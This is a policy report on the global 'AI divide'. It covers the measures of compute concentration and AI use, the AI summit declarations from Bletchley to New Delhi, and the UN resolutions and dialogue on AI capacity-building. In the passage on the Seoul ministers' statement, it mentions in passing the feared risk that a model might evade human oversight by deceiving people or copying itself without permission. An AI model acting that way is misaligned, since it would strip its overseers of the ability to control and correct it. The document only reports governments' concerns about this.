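# The "AI divide": unequal access to AI in summit and United Nations diplomacy

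## What the AI divide is and how it is measured

The AI divide is the gap between countries in access to artificial intelligence and in the capacity to build, adapt and govern it. The term appears in the closing statements of the AI summits that governments have held since 2023, and in United Nations resolutions and forums on AI since 2024. The divide matters most to governments of the Global South, a loose diplomatic name for the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania. Many of them ask for help in gaining skills, infrastructure and institutions, which UN officials call capacity-building.

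The term "AI divide" is tied to a dispute over what international AI governance should do first. The access framing gives priority to spreading AI's benefits and the means to build it, while the frontier-safety framing gives priority to preventing severe harm from frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. How wide the divide looks, and what would close it, depends heavily on what one counts.

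### Digital divide, AI divide, compute divide

"Digital divide" is an older term than "AI divide" and "compute divide", and dates from the 1990s. It means the gap between people or countries that have usable internet, devices and digital skills and those that do not. Compute means the specialised chips and data centres on which developers train and run AI models. The compute divide is the part of the AI divide that concerns who has compute, where it is located and who controls it.

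The World Bank's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* lists four things a country needs to benefit fully from AI: reliable and affordable internet, a digitally skilled population, local data that make AI tools accurate, and enough computing power. Gaps in the first two make up the old digital divide, which now forms the bottom layer of the AI divide. Unequal computing power is the compute divide. A lack of local data belongs to neither. A country with excellent broadband may still find that models handle its main language badly because so little text in that language exists online.

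The term "AI divide" had entered United Nations texts by March 2024, when the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI. "Compute divide" was in use by 2020, with a different meaning. Nur Ahmed and Muntasir Wahed used it that year in the subtitle of *The De-democratization of AI* for the gap between universities and the large companies that can outspend them on AI research. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues used it in the same sense in early 2024. Later that year, *Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, a group centred on the Oxford Internet Institute, described a "global compute divide" between countries, which is the sense relevant to diplomacy.

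### Access or capacity

The fullest official account of the AI divide is in the first report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the United Nations (2026) released on 1 July 2026. The General Assembly established the panel of 40 experts in 2025. Its members serve in a personal capacity, so the report's wording does not commit any government.

Section 2.4 of the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) contains two definitions, one straight after the other. The narrow one is the gap between those who have access to AI and those who do not. The panel then argues that access is too thin a test and puts three capacities in its place:

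- Infrastructure: the physical base for building and running AI systems, including compute within a country's borders.
- Talent: the ability to train, attract and keep AI specialists, along with general AI literacy.
- Governance and public service: the ability to understand, guide, regulate and support AI development.

For the third capacity, the panel cites UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development agency, which counts 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, that take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. The count of 118 measures only participation, so it does not show whether a country employs anyone who could evaluate an AI model.

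The choice of definition affects both the remedies and which countries count as disadvantaged. An AI company could close much of a divide in access with a free app and a cheap data plan, but closing a divide in capacity takes years and requires power stations, doctoral programmes and regulators with technical staff. Most rich countries are clearly not disadvantaged under the narrow definition, but many are under the wide one, since the panel judges that most governments in advanced economies lack the technical staff to keep up with AI.

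How much compute a country needs at home is less settled. The panel writes that domestic compute is increasingly necessary for autonomy, leverage and national security. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) instead emphasizes that developing countries can benefit without building "trillion-dollar, all-purpose models", though it adds that importing AI tools is not enough and that countries must adapt them to local languages and institutions. The two positions are partly compatible, because adapting an existing model takes far less compute than training a frontier one, particularly if the existing model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download, run and alter its trained parameters. But a government that worries about a foreign supplier cutting it off will want more domestic hardware than one that only wants better crop forecasts.

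### From technology to economic outcomes

The panel also sets out five stages through which AI comes to affect an economy: technology, access, adoption, diffusion and economic outcomes. Technology is what exists somewhere in the world, such as models and data centres. Access depends on internet connections, cloud services and APIs, which let a company's software use someone else's model. Adoption begins when an organisation builds AI into its daily work and decisions, which requires skills, usable data and a willingness to change procedures. Diffusion is the uneven spread of AI from those first adopters to other firms, sectors and regions. Economic outcomes are the effects on productivity, employment and market structure.

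In a hypothetical country of 20 million people, nearly everyone owns a smartphone, a leading chatbot is free to use, and any business with a credit card can buy API access. On the narrow definition, this country has no AI divide. Its health ministry wants a model to flag high-risk pregnancies, but the clinics keep their records on paper and the model performs poorly in the main rural language. Most businesses are informal, with two or three workers, and their owners cannot tell whether a subscription would pay for itself. One bank and one mobile operator in the capital adopt AI, shrink their call centres and start paying a cloud company abroad every month. Survey results on AI use look good, but output per worker outside those two firms has barely changed.

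The United Nations panel cites electricity as a historical precedent. Electricity reached factories decades before clear productivity gains appeared, because owners first had to redesign the factories around electric motors. A more successful example comes from India, where AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, and where a care network already existed to treat the patients identified. Both examples support the claim that access is only an early step. They are weaker evidence of how long the later steps take in poor countries, and the panel concedes that research on AI's effects comes mainly from high-income, English-language settings.

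### How concentrated compute is

Most well-known figures about the divide describe the first stage of that chain. According to the panel, the United States hosted 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters, public and private, in 2025. China hosted 15% and the rest of the world 10%. US institutions produced 59 notable AI models that year, Chinese institutions 35, and institutions elsewhere 13.

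The panel does not give the compute shares per person, but the division is simple. With round populations of 0.35 billion for the United States, 1.4 billion for China and 6.5 billion for everyone else:

| | Share of known compute | Population (billions) | Share per billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 75% | 0.35 | about 214 |
| China | 15% | 1.4 | about 11 |
| Rest of the world | 10% | 6.5 | about 1.5 |

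Per person, the United States hosts about 20 times as much of this compute as China and about 140 times as much as all other countries combined.

The ratio of 140 is rough because it omits secret clusters and counts only the 500 largest known ones. If the true split were 65% for the United States and 20% for the rest of the world, with China unchanged, the ratio would fall by more than half, to about 60, but the gap would still be very large.

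A more serious problem is that "the rest of the world" groups Germany, Japan and the Gulf states with Chad. Even the rich members have little computing power by American standards. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to contain less than a single Amazon-Anthropic site in Indiana. But the rich members still have far more than the poorest countries, so the average overstates how much a low-income country has. The ratio also does not measure who uses the computing power, since a data centre in Virginia can serve a customer in Nairobi.

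### Where compute stands, who owns it, who makes the chips

Hosting compute is one of several ways a country can have it, and the Oxford researchers have done the most to distinguish between them. For their first study, Lehdonvirta and colleagues examined the websites and customer interfaces of six large cloud companies, three American and three Chinese, as they stood in October 2023. They listed every "cloud region", a cluster of linked data centres that a customer can choose, and recorded which of Nvidia's main AI chips each one offered. They found 187 regions in 39 countries, but only 101 of them, in 30 countries, offered any of the chips.

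They then sorted countries by the quality of the chips. The "Compute North" consisted of the United States, China and 15 other countries with chips powerful enough for training, which means creating a model. India was the only one of those 15 in the Global South. Another 13 countries, the "Compute South", had only older chips, better suited to inference, which means running a finished model. The remaining countries formed the "Compute Desert", which included every low-income country and some rich ones, such as Norway and Finland.

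The tiers matter to the researchers because a state can most easily enforce rules on hardware inside its borders. A Compute North government could require an audit before a developer trains a model in its territory. A Compute South government could at best decide which finished systems run on local machines, and a government in the Desert can do neither through compute.

The method's weakness is that it records the types of chip in a region but not their number, so a region with a few hundred chips counts the same as one with tens of thousands. China had 27 regions with AI chips and the United States had 22, although China's chips were mostly older models and no region there offered the most advanced one. The ten experts the researchers interviewed thought true quantities would make the American lead look larger. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies, has since worked with Oxford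 to develop the method, and its *The geography of AI compute* notes the same limitation. The count also leaves out private clusters and Google's own AI chips.

This first census could show only territorial control. In 2025, *AI Compute Sovereignty*, by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, added two more levels to the amount of AI compute on a country's territory: the nationality of the companies that own the data centres and the nationality of the companies that supply the chips. A data centre in Brazil that belongs to an American company and runs on Nvidia chips is Brazilian at the first level and American at the other two.

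The new census covered nine cloud companies, with three European ones added, and found 132 regions with AI chips in 33 countries, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. Of those countries, 24 had hardware for training and nine had hardware for inference only. The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI* gives the count by operator. Side by side, the two levels look very different:

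| Regions with AI chips | United States | China | Europe | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On its territory | 26 | 22 | 27 (EU only) | 57 |
| Run by its companies | 87 | 39 | 6 | 0 |

At least 61 of the regions that American companies run must therefore be outside the United States, and foreign companies must run at least 21 of the EU's 27 regions. The zero in the last column should be read with caution because the researchers included only American, Chinese and European companies, which left out smaller local providers. The third level is more concentrated still, with Nvidia supplying most of the chips and Taiwanese factories making the great majority of them.

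The new census lists only South Africa in Africa and only Brazil in South America. The 2023 census also listed older AI chips in Argentina, Chile and Peru, but the researchers changed the set of companies between the two censuses, so the difference may not reflect a decline.

Each level gives a different government some power over the data centre. The host state can apply its own law and inspect the building. The owner's home state may be able to make the company hand over data. Under the US Cloud Act of 2018, American police can obtain a warrant for data that an American company holds in any country. The chip vendor's home state can restrict exports, as the United States does towards China. So a country that pays for a data centre in the name of sovereignty may gain only the host state's powers. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examines 775 data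 centre projects outside the United States and estimates that American companies operate 48% of them by investment value. The paper uses investment as a stand-in for computing capacity and describes the result as an initial estimate.

Reports on the UN panel's figures often confuse these levels. The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel warns the window to govern the* (2026) said that the United States "controls" about three-quarters of leading AI compute, but the panel had written that this compute was located in the United States. Because American companies also run a lot of compute abroad, the share under some form of American control is probably higher than 75%.

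### Who uses AI

Figures on use measure a later stage in the panel's chain, somewhere between access and adoption. The most frequent series comes from Microsoft, itself a large seller of AI. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company estimates the share of working-age people in 147 economies who actively use AI tools. Microsoft starts with anonymised data on the use of its products and adjusts for people who lack a computer or use a phone. These adjustments affect the estimates most in poorer countries, where phones are often the main device, so the estimates are probably least certain there.

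Microsoft put AI use in the second quarter of 2026 at 18.8% of working-age people worldwide, 28.8% in the Global North and 16.2% in the Global South, according to the Chinese news site ifeng's *Microsoft Report* (2026). Microsoft (2026) had put the first-quarter rates at 27.5% in the North and 15.4% in the South. The gap widened from 12.1 to 12.6 percentage points, and news coverage described a growing divide. The ratio barely changed, with the North's rate 1.79 times the South's in the first quarter and 1.78 times in the second.

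National rates of AI use also don't always match where compute is located. Norway was in the Compute Desert in October 2023, but 48.6% of its working-age people used AI in early 2026, compared with 31.3% in the United States. A rich, well-connected population can use AI heavily on machines in other countries. Whether such a country is on the right side of the divide depends on which of the panel's two definitions is used.

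North and South are crude categories, and a finer split by income shows a much steeper drop. In figures from 2025, Liu, Huang and Wang, in *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?*, a World Bank working paper, estimated the share of internet users who use ChatGPT:

| Country income group | Internet users who use ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| High | 24% |
| Upper-middle | 5.8% |
| Lower-middle | 4.7% |
| Low | 0.7% |

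Among internet users, the rate in high-income countries is about 34 times that in low-income countries. A lack of internet access therefore cannot explain the gap, though slow or expensive connections may. The ratio would be larger across whole populations, because a much smaller share of people in low-income countries have internet access.

Middle-income countries produced more than 40% of ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025, led by Brazil, India, Indonesia and Viet Nam, according to the World Bank's *Strengthening AI Foundations* (2025). Middle-income countries have roughly three-quarters of the world's population, so their share of traffic is still well below their share of people, but it puts them in a very different position from the low-income countries also grouped under the label "Global South".

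## The summit statements from Bletchley to New Delhi

Governments issued a joint statement at each of the four AI summits from 2023 to 2026. None of the statements is legally binding, so a comparison has to rest on their order of priorities, choice of verbs and signatories. Over the four statements, access to AI moved from a single sentence to the opening section. The proposed remedies grew much more slowly, and the term "AI divide" appeared at only one summit.

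| Statement | Signatories | US, UK and China | Term for the gap | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | All three | "digital divide", "development gap" | General support for capacity-building |
| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | US and UK | "AI and digital divides" | Education, digital literacy, joint research |
| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | China | "digital divides" | Capacity-building and a Public Interest AI platform |
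| New Delhi, February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency | All three | None | A voluntary charter and shared platforms |

### Bletchley, November 2023

The United Kingdom called the first meeting the AI Safety Summit, and most of *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) is about frontier AI. The signatories warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from deliberate misuse or from systems that escape human control. They planned to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to write risk-based policies at home, with tools for testing models.

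Only one sentence mentions developing countries. In it, the signatories note the importance of "bridging the digital divide" and "welcome" policies that "could help developing countries strengthen AI capacity building". This is weaker than their language on frontier risk, where they "resolve" to intensify their cooperation and support a research network. No signatory committed any funding. The older term "digital divide" also does not cover compute.

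Only a few governments of the Global South signed this safety-centred text, including Brazil, China, India and Indonesia. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were the only African signatories.

### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and the United Kingdom co-hosted the second summit. It produced a leaders' declaration with an annex and, a day later, a ministers' statement. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, contains all three texts.

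The leaders described safety, innovation and inclusivity as "interrelated goals", which put inclusivity level with safety for the first time. They also called for cooperation "to bridge AI and digital divides between and within countries". This was the first mention of the AI divide in the summit texts, and it came two months after the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which the leaders cite. The signatories were the EU and ten countries: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. All ten countries are rich and on the favourable side of the divide, at least in access.

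The leaders still gave more practical detail on safety than on inclusivity. Their annex is entirely about safety science, with plans for a network of public institutes that would share tests and information about models, and there is no annex on inclusivity. The leaders linked the two goals once, when they presented international work on safety research as a way for AI's benefits to reach the whole world equitably.

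A wider group of countries backed the ministers' statement, including India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda. It has six paragraphs on safety, four on innovation and three on inclusivity. Under safety, the ministers singled out the dangers that a model might give real help to someone trying to make chemical or biological weapons, or might evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

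They then agreed to work with companies and academics to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without mitigation, with the "ambition" of having proposals ready before the next summit in France. One such threshold might be a model's ability to guide a novice through the hard steps of making a nerve agent. A developer whose model crossed it would need strong safeguards before release.

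The inclusivity part has nothing comparable. The ministers committed to AI education, capacity-building and digital literacy, and recognised a need for joint research and talent development with developing countries, but they set no deadline and offered no money or compute. The UN's scientific panel later defined the divide by three capacities: talent, governance and infrastructure. These promises mostly concern talent, barely touch governance and omit infrastructure. The ministers did promise to ease access to "AI-related resources", but that promise comes under innovation and is meant for small firms, universities and individuals, not countries without data centres.

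China is missing from both lists, although its representatives took part in person, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Brazil and Ireland, which had signed at Bletchley, are missing too.

### Paris, February 2025

France co-chaired the third summit with India and renamed it the AI Action Summit. The final statement, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), has six main priorities, and the first is "Promoting AI accessibility to reduce digital divides". The signatories also stressed the urgency of helping developing countries build their own AI capacities.

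The Paris statement uses "digital divides" three times and never uses "AI divide", but it goes further in substance than the Seoul statement. It is the only summit statement to mention compute, which it lists with data, talent, auditing and financing among the things a new Public Interest AI platform would support.

The Paris statement cut safety to a single short paragraph. The signatories commended the work of Bletchley and Seoul and took note of the voluntary commitments made there. The statement doesn't use the word "frontier" or report on the risk thresholds. Of the 27 countries that had set the threshold task in Seoul, 21 signed it. They didn't strictly break a promise, because the ministers had stated only an ambition, but they didn't set a new date either.

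Criticism began before the summit opened, because Transformer's *Leaked* had published a draft dated 30 January. The final text is almost identical, so the criticism applies to it as well. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, called the draft "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk". Herbie Bradley, formerly of the UK AI Safety Institute, found nothing concrete in it on technical research or government testing of AI systems. Nicolas Moës of The Future Society, a think tank, thought the Public Interest AI platform "promising" but wanted stronger international efforts against systemic risks.

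The hosts had two answers. Transformer reported that Anne Bouverot, who led the summit for France, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction" and said there was "no evidence" for them. France had signed a warning of such harm at Bletchley fifteen months earlier. The second answer, which was much better, concerned the concentration of power. Martin Tisné, the founder of the organisation behind the platform, told Fortune (2025) that AI might concentrate power in a few firms with proprietary models, or open models might spread it. This is a good reason to put access first, but it doesn't justify leaving out the thresholds, because someone can accept it and still fear catastrophic risk.

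The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign, for different reasons. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) summarise both countries' reasons in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection from the think tank Carnegie India. The British government said the statement lacked clarity on global governance and did not go far enough on national security. The American position came from a speech by Vice President JD Vance, who wanted the discussion to focus more on AI's opportunities and warned that excessive European regulation could hold back innovation.

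Neither reason was an objection to wider access. Governments focused on access were also not the only ones to drop the language of safety. Within days of the summit, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and in June 2025 the United States turned its own safety institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

### What the Public Interest AI platform has raised and spent

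The platform became Current AI, a nonprofit that launched during the Paris summit. Current AI's *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025) put the initial investment at $400 million. The core partners were the French government, Google, Salesforce and four philanthropies, including the Ford and MacArthur foundations. Nine countries joined as partners, among them Chile, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria. President Emmanuel Macron said that Current AI would give many partners access to data, infrastructure and computing power.

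The organisation hopes to mobilise $2.5 billion over five years, but by July 2026 commitments stood at just over $400 million, including €100 million from France, according to The Next Web's *A $400M nonprofit backed by France and DeepMind*. That total had hardly changed since the launch. Spending has also been slow. The organisation made its first grants in June 2026, sixteen months after the Paris summit, giving $3.2 million, or about 0.8% of the commitments, to four organisations in Kenya, Lebanon and the Brazilian Amazon.

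The grants pay for datasets in more than 50 African languages, offline tools that keep Indigenous communities' data in their own territory, and software for auditing AI systems. Current AI has also worked with the Indian government's language unit on Suno Sutra, a pocket-sized device that runs AI in 22 Indian languages without an internet connection. In July 2026, Current AI released Alpha Chat, an open-source chatbot that ten organisations built in seven weeks. The $3.2 million in grants does not include the cost of Suno Sutra or Alpha Chat, so total spending is higher.

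Ayah Bdeir, Current AI's chief executive, told reporters, "Scale is not always the measure." That is a fair reply for language data, since a good dataset in a neglected language can cost little and still improve every model that trains on it. It is much less convincing for compute. The Indian conglomerate Reliance alone has pledged $110 billion over seven years for AI and data infrastructure, 275 times Current AI's commitments.

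France also sponsored a separate Paris Charter on Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest, which supports open models and shared standards. Only ten countries, including India and Nigeria, endorsed it (MLex, *Paris charter on public-interest AI, open models endorsed by ten nations*, 2025).

### New Delhi, February 2026

India hosted the first summit in the Global South and named it the AI Impact Summit. The New Delhi Declaration (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026) puts "Democratizing AI Resources" first in its list of themes but sixth out of seven in its preamble, so the order may not reflect priority. The signatories want AI resources to be cheaper and easier to get, so that all countries can "develop, adopt and deploy AI". Developing AI takes more than access, so on paper this goal is closer to the wide definition of the divide than to the narrow one.

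Even so, the declaration does not contain the terms "divide", "compute", "frontier", "safety", "developing countries" or "Global South". The signatories call for wider access without saying who lacks it or who has most of it. Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, similarly complained that the declaration sidestepped the concentration of computing power, data and know-how in a few economies and corporations. The omission probably made it easier for the United States and China to sign.

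The word "voluntary", by contrast, occurs ten times. It describes the charter on access, a collection of successful AI projects called the Global AI Impact Commons, a network of scientific institutions and several sets of guiding principles. The signatories only "take note" of most of these, which in diplomatic language is weaker than "welcome" and much weaker than "commit".

Singh and colleagues counted references to safety in the four declarations, apparently including the word "safe". They found 15 at Bletchley, 14 in the Seoul leaders' text, six in Paris and none in New Delhi. The count slightly understates the attention given to safety in New Delhi. One of the summit's working groups, "Safe and Trusted AI", proposed an AI Safety Commons, a shared store of tools for testing AI systems in the Global South. The declaration called this theme "Secure and Trusted AI", and the signatories recognised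 a "Trusted AI Commons" of tools and benchmarks that anyone can use and adapt. If somebody maintains it, it could serve both access and safety by helping a government without a safety institute to test a model in the country's own languages.

Press reports give different totals for the countries that endorsed the declaration, mainly because the list kept growing and reporters mixed countries with organisations. Business Today (2026) gave 86 countries on 21 February. Adding the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency, makes 88. The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* quoted an official release that gave this figure, although the headline says 81. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then brought the total to 91, as New Kerala's *91 Nations Unite Under New Delhi AI Declaration* reported. The ministry lists 90 countries and the two organisations,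 for a total of 92.

This is the longest list of the series, and it includes Russia as well as the United States, the United Kingdom and China. Twelve African states are on it, up from three at Bletchley and seven in Paris, but they make up fewer than a quarter of the continent's 54. Nigeria and South Africa, two of Africa's largest economies, signed in Paris but are missing from this list. The African Union Commission is also missing.

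### The Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI

The charter is the summit's main instrument on access. The declaration describes it in a single sentence. Joining is voluntary and creates no legal obligations. The charter is meant to widen access to "foundational AI resources", encourage innovation that fits local needs and make AI ecosystems more resilient, all within national laws. These resources are roughly what a developer needs to start work, such as compute, datasets and open-source models. The description does not specify a fund, an amount of compute or a supplier.

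The signatories of the declaration took note of the charter, and Singh and colleagues put the number of countries and organisations that endorsed it at 25. Some accounts suggest broader support. Harvard's Ash Center, for example, wrote that the declaration's signatories had endorsed the charter.

The Ash Center criticizes governments for using the term "diffusion" without defining it. The term could mean the number of people who use AI tools, the number of local entrepreneurs who build on them, or the share of the economy that AI reaches. The number of users can rise without the other two, which is why the UN panel separates access from diffusion.

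Supporters put more weight on the change of direction. The Statesman's *India AI Summit pushes 'democratic diffusion' of technology* summarised an article co-written by Kavita Bhatia, a senior official in India's national AI programme, which contrasted the "democratic diffusion" of AI capabilities with the concentration of resources. From outside the government, Takshashila Institution's *The India AI Impact Summit, Beyond the Headlines* (2026) welcomed the charter on economic grounds, arguing that in the long run a country gains more from spreading a general-purpose technology through its economy than from doing the most advanced research. The National, in the United Arab Emirates, titled an editorial *The New Delhi Declaration will help the Global South fight AI colonialism* (2026), which is optimistic given that the declaration's signatories promised no resources.

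Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, spoke for the American delegation. He rejected centralised global oversight of AI and urged other countries to gain access by building on American technology, Nolan reported. "Complete technological self-containment is unrealistic for any country", Kratsios argued, which is true of nearly every country today. But a government that followed his advice might own its data centres and still need Washington's permission to import the chips.

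Thirteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and India's Sarvam AI, signed a separate set of New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. They agreed to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems, and to improve testing in underrepresented languages and cultures. Usage figures for poor countries are uncertain and models often work badly in their languages, so both steps would help in measuring and closing the divide. At Seoul, sixteen companies had signed commitments about severe risks from frontier models. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, complained that delegates in New Delhi had talked urgently in the corridors about loss of control and national security, but that none of this reached the official outcome. The computer scientist Stuart Russell was more hopeful and said it was a good sign that there were any commitments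 at all.

### Geneva, June 2027

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives two priorities. The first, AI as a driver of prosperity and progress "for all", is a broad promise of access. The second, "trustworthy, responsible and safe use", brings back the word "safe". The council appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, as its delegate for overall coordination, and it expects the main event to cost about 6 million Swiss francs.

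The plans for access are still general. The Swiss minister Albert Rösti said in July 2026 that one of the questions Switzerland wanted to stress was everyone's participation in AI, including that of developing countries, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). A series of preparatory events called Road to Geneva will take proposals from governments, companies, researchers and civil society, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026).

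Singh and colleagues want the summit to open talks on an institution modelled on CERN that would audit AI models independently. Testing a frontier model is expensive, and those able to do it at present are mostly large companies and a few state institutes. A shared institution could give developing countries and start-ups access to the same tools. The proposal would have to overcome objections from the United States, which said in New Delhi that it strongly opposed any mechanism for global governance of AI.

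## United Nations resolutions and what has followed them

More than half of the UN's 193 members are missing from every summit statement so far. All 193 have a seat in the General Assembly, and any of them can ask for a vote. In 2024 the Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI without a vote, the first led by the United States and the second by China. The first decision in each resolution concerns the AI divide.

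### The American and Chinese resolutions of 2024

The UN General Assembly adopted both resolutions in 2024. The American-led one is 78/265, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems*, and the Chinese-led one is 78/311, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence*. In the first operative paragraph of each, the Assembly resolves to bridge "the artificial intelligence and other digital divides between and within countries". The sponsor counts below come from ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*.

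| | 78/265 (US-led) | 78/311 (Chinese-led) |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 21 March 2024 | 1 July 2024 |
| Sponsors | 123 co-sponsors, including China | More than 140 |
| The divides | "existing" | "continue to widen" |
| Safety | 17 measures, most of them on testing, safeguards, privacy and transparency | A general principle and a few measures |
| Finance for poor countries | One of several means to mobilise "urgently" | More "financing and technical assistance" |
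| Mentions of compute | One | None |

The American sponsors tied access to a standard by saying that developing countries should get help towards AI systems that are "safe, secure and trustworthy". Governments should also encourage testing before release and let outsiders report incidents. Such a standard can shut people out, since a start-up in Accra may be unable to afford a certificate that a large company can easily buy. The Assembly therefore added that the standard must "promote, not hinder" digital transformation and equitable access.

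The resolution links access to AI with safety, but it defines "safe" very broadly, and mostly not in terms of frontier risks. The definition covers only civilian systems and requires them to be explainable, ethical, privacy-preserving and "sustainable development oriented", among other things. The resolution does not mention the catastrophic harm and loss of human control that governments had warned of at Bletchley four months earlier. The closest it comes is a reference in the preamble to accidents and malicious actors.

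The Chinese sponsors wrote less about risk and more about practical help, such as training courses, joint research laboratories and capacity-building centres. They asked for this help from developed countries and from "those developing countries in a position to do so", a group that plainly includes China. Despite the sponsors' rivalry, both texts include requests for money, training and technology, and Fu Cong, China's UN ambassador, called them complementary.

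Neither resolution covers compute in any detail. The American text mentions it once, in a phrase about helping developing countries to "harness data and compute resources", and the Chinese text has only the general word "infrastructure". Neither includes a sum of money. The only firm deadline in the Chinese text is for a report that the Secretary-General is to write "within existing resources".

### "Non-discriminatory" business and "mutually agreed" transfers

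In resolution 78/311, the Assembly calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. Taken literally, this means that governments and suppliers should treat customers and investors from all countries equally. American technology restrictions do not meet that standard because they are designed to single out China. Ten days before the Assembly adopted the resolution, the US Treasury had proposed a rule to restrict and monitor American investment in Chinese AI, computer chips and quantum computing. Fu told reporters that such actions did not foster an inclusive business environment and asked Washington to lift them, ABC News reported.

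The phrase had already appeared, almost word for word, in paragraph 9 of the American resolution, in a passage on the private sector and competition. China's diplomats gave it a separate paragraph and a stronger verb. The Assembly had "recognized" a need in March, and it now "called upon" the international community to act. The United States could accept this because the text doesn't define discrimination or mention export controls, so Washington can maintain that a national security measure is not discrimination.

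The dispute over equal treatment matters little to most poor countries. In a perfectly non-discriminatory market, Chad could buy chips at the price Germany pays, but it still could not afford many. Equal treatment helps countries that have money but face a ban, most obviously China.

The other important phrase is "transfer of technology on mutually agreed terms", which appears in some form twice in each resolution. It means that the owner of a technology must consent to its transfer. If a university in Malawi asked an American company for the parameters of a closed model, or for a rack of chips at a tenth of the list price, the company could refuse, quote the full price or attach conditions without violating the resolutions.

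General Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations, and even if they were binding, the phrase would let the technology's owner refuse. Governments that host large technology companies would probably not have accepted the text without it, and companies forced to hand over technology might simply avoid the countries that asked. Open-weight models partly avoid the problem because the developer has already offered everyone the same terms, but there is no equivalent for chips.

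### The Compact, the panel and the Geneva dialogue

The Assembly then adopted the Global Digital Compact in September 2024 as an annex to resolution 79/1. An expert advisory body that Secretary-General António Guterres set up in 2023 had recommended a scientific panel, a global dialogue and a global fund. Governments included the panel and the dialogue in the Compact, as IISD's *UN Drives Global Cooperation on AI Governance* recounts. They were much more cautious about the fund and only asked Guterres for "innovative voluntary financing options" to consider.

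Guterres delivered a report on those options in July 2025. The United Nations page tracking this part of the Compact, *Objective 5.9*, lists one milestone, submitting the report, and marks it "Completed". A government reading the page could easily overestimate how much financing had been completed.

Resolution 79/325, which the Assembly adopted by consensus on 26 August 2025, created both the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Dialogue's purposes include "closing the digital divides between and within countries", according to its mandate as quoted in Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*. Neither body can regulate or distribute money. Both are also fairly fragile, since the panel has a three-year remit and the Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027.

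The first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. In *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a Brookings Institution briefing, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) describe it as the first international AI forum to bring together all 193 member states. All 193 were invited, but the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* counts delegations from 163 countries, which is still nearly twice as many as signed in New Delhi. Guterres later said that 111 of them had never taken part in any discussion on AI. This can't be literally right, because the Assembly had already adopted several texts on AI, but it fits UNCTAD's finding that most of the Global South had been absent from the main governance initiatives.

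One of the four thematic sessions was about bridging the AI divide. The co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, afterwards published a summary with four areas of "emerging convergence". According to the UN Innovation Network's digest, *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the second area concerns divides in infrastructure, connectivity, computing power, data, skills and institutions, which shape "which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI". The co-chairs also wrote that countries must build "capacity, not access alone", a position the scientific panel had taken days earlier.

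This is a clearer diagnosis than the resolutions of 2024 gave. Computing power is now listed as a separate divide, and CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* notes calls for more investment in it. But "convergence" is two ambassadors' judgement of what they heard, and no government has agreed to it line by line. The co-chairs describe sustained investment as essential without saying who should invest, how much or by when. The South Centre (2026), an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, had asked in Geneva for commitments backed by financing and measurable progress.

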